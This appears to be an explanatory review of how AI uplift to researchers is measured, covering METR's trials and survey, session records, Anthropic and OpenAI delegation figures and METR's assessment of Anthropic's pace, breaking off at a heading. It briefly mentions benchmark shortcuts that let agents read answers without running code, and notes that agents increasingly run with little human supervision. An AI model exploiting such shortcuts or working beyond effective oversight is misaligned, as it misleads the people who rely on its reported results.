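Practice with AI made people's choices worse. In another of the studies, participants who had to do two tasks with AI before choosing freely used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by working alone. The AI group was also more likely to believe that AI was faster on those tasks. These were trivial tasks in a chat window, and a researcher who delegates a day's work could save far more time, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will learn from experience where AI helps.

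Part of the problem may be that people misjudge what they know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises research by Fügener and colleagues in which this led people to delegate poorly to AI, while AI delegated efficiently to people.

Giving AI the wrong task can make work worse as well as slower. In an experiment with consultants, described in MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved performance by as much as 40% on work within its abilities, but on a task beyond them, people who used it did worse by an average of 19 percentage points. Some wrong answers looked credible, so the consultants couldn't easily tell that they had given AI the wrong task. D^3 Institute at Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023, and models can now do much that they couldn't then.

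## How can uplift be measured when few people will work without AI?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare people working with AI to people working without it. But fewer and fewer people will agree to work without AI, and many who agree withhold the tasks they least want to do without it, as METR (2026) found with its developers. METR also thinks such trials may get more expensive, because the extra effort needed to do the same work without AI keeps growing. Evaluators have therefore looked for comparisons that require people to give up AI for only a few hours, or not at all.

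### Comparing one model with another

One option is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get, as METR did in its November 2026 pilot with the script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active human time to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back the work AI helps with most or switch to dashboards they wouldn't have built by hand.

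Fable 5's speedup over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 sped people up or slowed them down. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, as the early-2025 tools did to METR's developers, Fable 5 makes them 1.5 times as fast.

Evaluators could compare each new model with the one before and multiply the results, so three steps of 1.8x would give 5.8x. But to turn this into a speedup over no AI, somebody has to do the task without AI at least once. The task can also become too easy. There is a limit to how fast a script can run, and once both groups get close to it within an hour, the comparison no longer distinguishes the models.

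The speedup factor also depends on the level of improvement at which the groups are compared. If the Opus group had made half of its improvement in the first two hours, and the Fable group had matched that in 30 minutes, the speedup would be 4 at that point and 1.8 at the end. Neither figure includes what the Fable group achieved in its remaining 3.6 hours, when it could improve on the Opus group's final result.

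METR stops the clock when only the agent is working. This makes sense if a laboratory is short of researchers' attention, since they can do something else in the meantime. But as agents need less supervision, researchers' active hours can fall towards zero, and the measured speedup then grows without limit even if the faster script is finished no sooner. It therefore helps to know how well each model does the same task alone. If Fable 5 alone did as well as people using it, the 1.8 would mostly reflect what the model can do by itself.

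The pilot was mainly meant to test the method, and METR publishes notes like this one as unpolished updates with less review than its research posts. The 1.8 also comes from a kind of optimisation problem that recent models are unusually good at, so the gap between the two models could be smaller over a researcher's whole week.

Adding more models to a trial is fairly cheap. In a note on a trial of AI help for novices in biology, METR (2026) points out that most of the costs are fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once there are participants. That trial cost $1.9 million. Two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to the note.

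### Giving agents to people who don't use them yet

People who haven't started using agents don't have to give anything up to join a control group. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on a trial that began in March with social scientists who weren't yet using coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months of Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects, but they didn't submit or post more papers.

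The control group could still use AI. In the group with Claude Code, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people an agent, which is usually smaller than the effect of using one. If the offer leads one researcher in ten to start 50% more projects, the group's average rises by only 5%.

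By that reasoning, 14% is a surprisingly large rise for such small differences in use. Perhaps the agent also helped people who would otherwise have used a chatbot for the same work.

The missing papers are harder to interpret. A project that began in the spring might not lead to a paper until next year, so six months may have been too short. Or the researchers may have started more projects than they could finish, like the scientists who told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

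Participants for this kind of trial are also getting harder to find. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. People who still don't use agents may expect little from them, and presumably very few people at an AI laboratory are non-users. Anthropic also followed around 250 researchers who had already adopted agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, and a language model rated their work higher, but this may be because productive researchers take up new tools sooner.

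### Reproducing papers with a near-perfect agent

People will still work without AI if the tasks are short and they want the experiment to succeed. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small trial of this kind in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* to measure how much time an agent saves once it has almost solved a benchmark.

In the benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to get the code running and report a particular result. Nadgir and colleagues corrected errors in the tasks and removed shortcuts, such as files that let an agent read the answer without running anything. On the 39 tasks of the corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Developers usually replace a benchmark with a harder one when scores get this high.

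For the trial, five members of the research team, all with a master's degree in data science, each tried to reproduce results from ten of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person did five papers by hand and five with an agent. Two or three people attempted each paper, for a total of 50 runs. When working by hand, they could search the web but could not use generative AI. For the other runs, they used GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, which had instructions to stop and ask for help if it couldn't solve a problem after two or three attempts. Each run had a three-hour limit.

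Runs by hand took 2.11 times as long as runs with the agent. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 2.7, assuming the reported standard error is on a logarithmic scale. The real speedup is probably larger, because five of the 25 runs by hand hit the three-hour time limit and were counted as taking three hours, however long they would have taken to finish. None of the runs with the agent hit the limit.

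In 19 of the 25 runs with the agent, it did everything itself once the person had started it. In three others, the person made minor suggestions. One run needed a lot of clarification at the start, and in another the person had to redirect the agent after major errors. In the remaining run, the agent spent a long time on the wrong approach before it stopped and proposed a better one, which worked once the person agreed.

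So although the experiment was about collaboration, it mostly measured delegation. It also counted the whole session, including when only the agent was working. Suppose a paper takes 105 minutes by hand and 50 with the agent, and the person spends ten of those 50 minutes starting the agent and reading its answer. The speedup is 2.1 for the whole session and 10.5 in active human time. METR's pilot used active human time, so its 1.8 and this experiment's 2.11 differ in which time they count as well as in what they compare.

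GPT-5.4 had scored 97.4% on the benchmark with the same software and reasoning setting. That score suggested it would finish most of the papers, but didn't indicate whether people would save half their time or nine-tenths. At a lower reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but only 51.3% in another agent program, so people using the other program might have gained much less.

The participants found the agent most useful for routine work. They said it helped set up the software environment in all 25 sessions and run the code in 23. Nadgir and colleagues also used AI to count the obstacles in the session logs. The agent fully or partly solved all but 2 of its 114 obstacles, while people working by hand left 11 of 60 unsolved. When both met the same kind of obstacle in the same paper, the agent recovered better 11 times, the person 6 times, and they tied 22 times.

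The trial's main weakness is that nobody knows whether the reproductions were correct, because they could be compared only with the results in the papers. The agent's own confidence may not help much. In separate tests on the benchmark, five GPT-5 models passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Anyone who needed to be sure would have to check every result, which would reduce the speedup.

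The participants also belonged to the team running the study and knew when they had the agent, so they may have worked differently without meaning to. Nadgir and colleagues published the session logs so that others can check for signs of this. They also note that people who reproduce a paper by hand learn how its code and data work, and that measuring only the time saved leaves out the loss of this learning.

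### Asking people how much AI helps

Experiments cover one task or one kind of task, while a survey can cover a whole job. METR ran its survey of technical workers between February and April 2026. More than a third of the 349 respondents were academics or PhD students, and a quarter were software engineers. The rest included researchers, founders and managers.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months without AI they would have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times come from the answers to these questions.

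Somebody who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value in one month without it. But METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to these two questions, so respondents probably didn't have one clear figure in mind. METR removed only 10 of its original 359 responses for poor quality, but about two thirds of respondents gave answers with some sign of inconsistency or carelessness.

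The median estimated speed gain was 3 times, but a few hours of work that suits AI can have a large effect on such an estimate. METR gives the example of a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. If someone spends a tenth of the week building it with AI, and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, they do 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks' worth of work in one week. METR was surprised that the gap between the gains in speed and value wasn't larger.

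METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they know better than most that developers in METR's early-2025 trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may suit their work less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' estimates are probably too high.

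Even if everyone overestimates, a survey can still show a trend. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If they overestimate by the same factor each time, dividing the 2026 figure by the 2025 figure cancels the error and gives a rise of about 54%. But the 2025 figure relies on memory, and people may remember the older tools as worse than they were. METR wants to ask the same people again in future years, which would avoid this problem.

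METR also asked how much of a month's salary people would give up to keep AI. The median answer was 29%. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because the question was hypothetical, a language model estimated the salaries, and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. METR suggests giving the question real consequences by taking away some people's AI for a month. If people agreed to this, it would also provide a small group doing their normal jobs without AI.

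### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence of how close its models are to automating research. According to METR, the surveys in the system cards (the reports Anthropic publishes with its models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. A later one, for Anthropic's Mythos model, was a poll of 130 people on Slack.

In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and pointed to its own finding that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic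 had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

A small sample makes it especially hard to rule something out. Suppose a company asks 18 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and all of them say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 15% of all its researchers could still say yes. Each answer also makes up more than 5% of the result, so miscounting even one matters.

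METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it. A survey could help detect such a speedup if respondents estimated its size as a number instead of judging whether a model can replace someone.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

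METR recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and more finely graded answers. In its report on its own survey, it also suggests asking managers and people who study productivity, because they may be less biased than the workers. Managers see what a team delivers but may not know how much of it AI made possible.

### Reading the records

Experiments take time to organise, but coding agents already record what people ask them to do. Amy Deng analysed Claude Code sessions at METR to see whether such records could be a quicker substitute for experiments. That analysis gave the speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times.

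Deng treats these figures as an upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially smaller, because the records leave out everything people did without the agent. If work that would have taken half of a person's week without AI is sped up 13 times, the uplift over the whole week is 1.86, while a speedup of 1.5 on the same share gives 1.2. Even if every estimate in the records is right, counting the rest of the week removes most of the difference between the two people.

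The true uplift could exceed this upper bound, because the language model may have underestimated how long some tasks would take by hand, and the records miss any gains outside the coding tool.

Outsiders can apply a similar method to public code. Epoch AI used Deng's approach on 7,524 code changes that OpenAI accepted into the public repository for Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Of the roughly 500 accounts that had contributed, Epoch focused on 41 that belonged to official collaborators. A repository shows only the finished changes, not how long people worked on them or what else they did that week.

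Records can also suggest a lower bound on uplift. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a note listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone must give individual researchers at Anthropic an uplift of more than 2. His estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, which he uses to convert the increase in code into a gain in value. Inferring uplift from a laboratory's overall pace requires even more assumptions, and when METR assessed Anthropic's pace, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

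### Which method for which question?

The main results are hard to compare because they differ in both the comparison and the unit.

| Evidence | Compared with | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | People using Opus 4.6 | Active human time on one task | 1.8 |
| Nadgir and colleagues' trial | People without AI | Session time on assigned papers | 2.11 |
| METR's survey | An imagined month without AI | Value of all work | 1.4 to 2 |
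| METR's transcripts | Estimated time by hand | Time on work given to AI | 1.5 to 13 |

To find out whether a new model helps its researchers more than the old one, a laboratory should randomly assign people to the two models. To find out whether AI saves any time on a certain kind of work, it needs some people to do that work without AI, which is easiest to arrange with short assigned tasks. Surveys cover a whole job, which neither experiment does, but they are probably better at showing whether the gain is growing than how large it is.

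Transcripts are most informative when the estimated speedup is low. If AI makes people only 1.5 times as fast on the work they chose to give it, their uplift over the whole week is very unlikely to be 3. If the transcripts show a speedup of 13, the uplift could be 1.2 or 5, depending mainly on how much of the week that work would have taken without AI.

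## How is work divided between people and agents in AI laboratories?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how their staff work with agents. These figures allow a rough test of the common claim that AI laboratories move faster mainly because their researchers use assistants, not because agents do research for them.

In any research project, somebody has to choose the question, design the experiment, write the code, run and watch the experiment, and judge the result. People choose the question and judge the result even when they delegate the work to an agent, since they set the task and check the outcome. We get better evidence of how the work is divided by looking at whether a person keeps stepping in while the agent designs, codes and runs the experiment, or leaves the agent alone until it has finished.

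### Who chooses the question?

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company also sorted the tokens its researchers' coding agents produced by type of work. The number of tokens grew for every type between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, because advice to drop a project may take one sentence while debugging it takes thousands of lines.

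OpenAI also interviewed researchers for its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

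In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic tested whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. The company found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when a researcher was about to go off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview's 64%.

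Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, letting it make every decision would beat the researchers more than half the time only if more than two thirds of their decisions were going off course. A researcher might reasonably use such a model for assistance, by asking it for a second opinion, but not hand over the decision.

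### Who designs the experiment?

Agents have designed whole series of experiments when given a clear score to improve. In April, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

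This was delegation, because the agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. It was only one project, and its result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Agents also did badly on the open research questions that Kirgis and colleagues set them, which had no such scoring rules. An Anthropic employee said that people usually have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them, about ten times as fast as before.

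### Who writes the code?

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

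People probably wrote only part of the 20% of code not attributed to Claude. Anthropic says this share includes automatically generated code, and that its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps. If people had written all of it, they would be writing more code than they used to, because 20% of eight times as much code is 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024.

The share of code written by AI also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted the earlier figure in March 2025, about seven months before it circulated.

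We could learn little about how people and agents divide the work from the share of code that agents write, even if it were measured perfectly. Suppose Ines tells an agent what each function should do, reads each one as it appears and asks for corrections. The agent writes all of the code, but she is involved throughout, so this is assistance. The next day she asks the agent to find out why her training runs keep crashing, and returns in the afternoon to an explanation and a one-line fix. She has delegated a day's work, but it adds only one line to the count of agent-written code, and having an agent watch a training run overnight would add none.

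The share of merged code that agents write is a poor measure of both delegation and assistance. It can approach 100% even if researchers delegate nothing, and it can stay the same when they delegate more. An agent that explains a paper or criticises a plan is assisting researchers, but it may write nothing that anyone merges.

Anthropic's data on whole sessions are more useful. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix.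 Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

Those sessions seem to be much better evidence of delegation than the share of code is. But another Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded, and engineers may have become better at choosing problems that Claude can solve.

### Who runs and watches the experiment?

OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company links this to Codex use but notes that its computing power also grew a lot.

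OpenAI's researchers also ask one another for less help. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where they seek technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has grown to make up for the decline. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Much of this change probably comes from agents assisting researchers rather than taking over their work. A researcher who used to ask a colleague why an experiment had failed now asks an agent, but may still fix the problem personally.

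Monitoring a training run is easier to hand over entirely to agents than writing inference code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without human intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. This code runs a finished model and delivers its answers, and Udinmwen (2026) describes the work in TechRadar as complex inference coding.

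The 79% may overstate how well the agents perform. If an agent misses a slow-developing fault in a training run, people may not notice for weeks, and until then the session can look like a success.

The 25% and Anthropic's 80% come from different companies, but both could be true of the same company, because an agent can write almost every line of a program and still need a person to get it working.

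### Who judges the result?

People make the final decisions at both companies, but they are no longer the only reviewers. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Human review has still become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to read.

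OpenAI's interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Sorting through the slop adds to the time people spend checking agents' work.

### What 3.1 agent workdays mean

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Fortune (2026) cited the new figure in describing how AI is helping to accelerate OpenAI's research, but running time doesn't measure how much faster the research became.

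eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the total running time includes agents launched by other agents. If one agent splits a job among five others and they duplicate each other's work, running time rises fivefold and the researcher may gain nothing. A slower agent also adds more hours for the same result.

Running time does limit how closely people can supervise agents. At 3.1 agent hours per researcher hour, an eight-hour day contains 24.8 agent hours, so even a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have only 19 minutes for each agent hour. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, which would leave about 10 minutes. Agents must therefore run unattended most of the time, although they may spend that time waiting for the researcher's next correction or producing something nobody will use.

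These averages also hide large differences between people. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October, the figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar pace of growth. OpenAI warns that the rise can partly reflect a switch to more expensive models. It also reports that by June, the top 1% of users across the company were regularly running more than 60 agent hours a day. A few people running large teams of agents could have accounted for much of the total while most of their colleagues still worked with one or two. By October, though, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

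### How often agents finish alone

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete a researcher's task without anyone stepping in, which is a more direct measure of delegation. The table groups these estimates by how long the task would take a person.

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

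These rates suggest that delegating such tasks without supervising the agent saved almost no time in March. If, as before, instructions and checking take 45 minutes and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, a three-hour task would have taken 3.06 hours on average in March and 2.37 in October. A six-hour task would have taken 5.97 hours in March and 4.65 in October. The October times are speedups of 1.27 and 1.29 over doing the tasks without an agent. Researchers who delegated these tasks in March must have gained mostly from reusing partial results or from steering the agent as it worked.

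OpenAI's September report supports the idea that people steered the agents' work. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The count doesn't distinguish a one-word approval from an hour of debugging.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The phrase "under human direction" is important because people intervened often.

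### Is the common claim right?

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share, with tasks weighted by human working time, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the merged code by May, so the share of code it writes can be much higher than the share of work it leads.

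The index implies a rough limit on the uplift from delegation alone. If 26% of a week's work took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the uplift could not exceed about 1.35 (1/0.74).

In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that, on work they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. But even if output only doubled, nearly all of the gain must have come from Claude assisting staff, because Claude had led less than 1% of the work a month earlier.

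By August this was less clear. Suppose uplift was exactly 2, slightly below what Thomas Kwa infers, in the note METR published, from the eightfold rise in code. Work that once took 100 hours would take 50, and delegation could account for up to 26 of the 50 hours saved. At an uplift of 4, it could account for up to 26 of the 75 hours saved.

The common claim therefore fit Anthropic well in early 2026, but by late summer it may have been only half right. The index could also understate delegation. An engineer who hands over a small, precisely specified bug has delegated it, but Claude may not count as leading because the prompt isn't broad. The weights would also understate the agents' share if they reflect the hours people spend now instead of the hours the work would take without AI. In addition, Claude supplies some of the ratings.

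### An outside check from a public contest

Both companies sell the agents they describe, so it helps to compare their accounts with a record they don't control. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The work resembles small-scale pretraining research, and some ideas from it have spread to larger models. For example, Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

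METR (2026) classified all 77 training-time records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. It rated how deep each idea was, from shallow changes such as upgrading a library to breakthroughs that others widely adopted. It also noted whether each idea was new, adapted from earlier work or imported directly.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Specialist teams had built all four agents specifically for this kind of work. One agent fused several steps of a calculation into a single GPU program, and another improved how such programs use memory. A third found a bug that people had missed for months, in which compiled code ignored one of the settings. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, and none of the ideas as new.

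The agents' four records are too few to show whether people still supply the important ideas. About a third of the records after the first 20 used new ideas. If agents used new ideas at the same rate, there would still be a 20% chance that none of their four records did (two thirds to the fourth power). Shallow work also matters more than the label suggests, since shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times.

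Like the laboratories' code counts, the contest's record doesn't show how work was divided between people and agents. Nobody outside the teams knows how much people directed the four agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. A contributor who worked with a coding assistant and submitted under their own name would count as a person. The record may therefore miss most assistance, and it doesn't show whether the four agents assisted people or were delegated the work. In a July note, METR (2026) adds that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

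Agents have since done better on a related track, where the aim is to use fewer training steps and most changes are restricted to the optimiser and its settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks in spring. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with a best result of 2,930. By August, the human record was 2,600. In an update by Prime Intellect, the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting code and the human record. Agents can do long stretches of optimisation alone, though they had not matched the best human result.

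### Records that would show the division

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four of them bear directly on who does what.

| Question | Metric | What a company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the big decisions? | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation |
| Who does the daily work? | Researcher time allocation | Hours spent designing, coding and analysing, and hours spent prompting agents and reviewing their output |
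| What can agents do unsupervised? | AI permission lists | Actions that agents may take with each level of human approval, including none |
| Who catches mistakes? | Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, the kind of review it had and when the defect came to light |

Of these, time allocation is probably the most useful for telling assistance from delegation. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to categorise what is on a researcher's screen and reports averages across all researchers. Those averages would show people moving from coding to reviewing, but that happens under both assistance and delegation. The order of events would distinguish the two. Ines is using an agent as an assistant if she corrects it every few minutes, and has delegated if three hours pass between her instructions and her review. Adding OpenAI's count of interventions per task would show how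 often she had to step in before the work succeeded.

Screen records don't capture the time researchers spend thinking away from a computer, which may be when they choose their research questions. The survey on high-stakes decisions would capture some of that thinking. Chan and colleagues suggest adding it to existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a large training run, so that people answer while they still remember how they reached the decision. But researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and companies may want to keep the answers secret because they reveal strategy.

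Lists of what agents are allowed to do would be easier to collect, but they show only the upper limit of what laboratories delegate. For example, a laboratory may allow an agent to launch experiments without approval while its researchers still start every run themselves.

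## How much does faster work by researchers speed up AI progress?

If AI doubles what every researcher at a laboratory gets done, the laboratory's models will still improve less than twice as fast. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because the laboratory pays for larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make the training runs larger. Finding better methods takes computing power and time as well as people.

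### Why models speed up less than people do

In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the rate of software progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power) is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers get twice as much done with the same computing power for experiments, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If better methods used to account for half of the improvement in models, and the other half came from larger training runs that keep growing at their old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.23.

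Some delays in research don't depend on how fast people work. Suppose Ines spends a day coding an experiment and then waits two days for a training run. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, the cycle shortens from 3 days to about 2.1, so she gets results 1.4 times as often. She could run several experiments at once, but she would need more GPUs.

Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before. To keep finding one a month, a laboratory has to increase its effort by 10% a month, and to keep finding two, it has to do so by 21%. After a year, each new improvement takes the faster laboratory about three times as much work as it takes the slower one. An uplift that doubled the pace at the start of the year would therefore no longer double it by the end.

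### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, released on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the pace of progress at a laboratory. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't try the unreleased models or ask to.

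The main figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, since ten points near the top of the scale may be a larger or smaller step than ten points near the bottom. Fithian found a similar problem with time horizons. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

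When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A single jump could also look like acceleration. The public models alone could be explained by a one-time leap at Claude Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the internal models METR added do not fit that explanation. A jump combined with faster growth is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. This was an informal exercise, with trend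 lines that an AI model drew on a published chart, but it shows how much the interpretation depends on a few data points.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They used other evidence besides the index, but outsiders can't judge how much it adds because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

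These findings apply to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

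### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring, by dprkay's count, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

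The interviews suggest that AI could have helped by letting researchers test more ideas. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly lead to better models this way, if there is enough computing power to run the extra experiments and some of them work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

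### The August risk report

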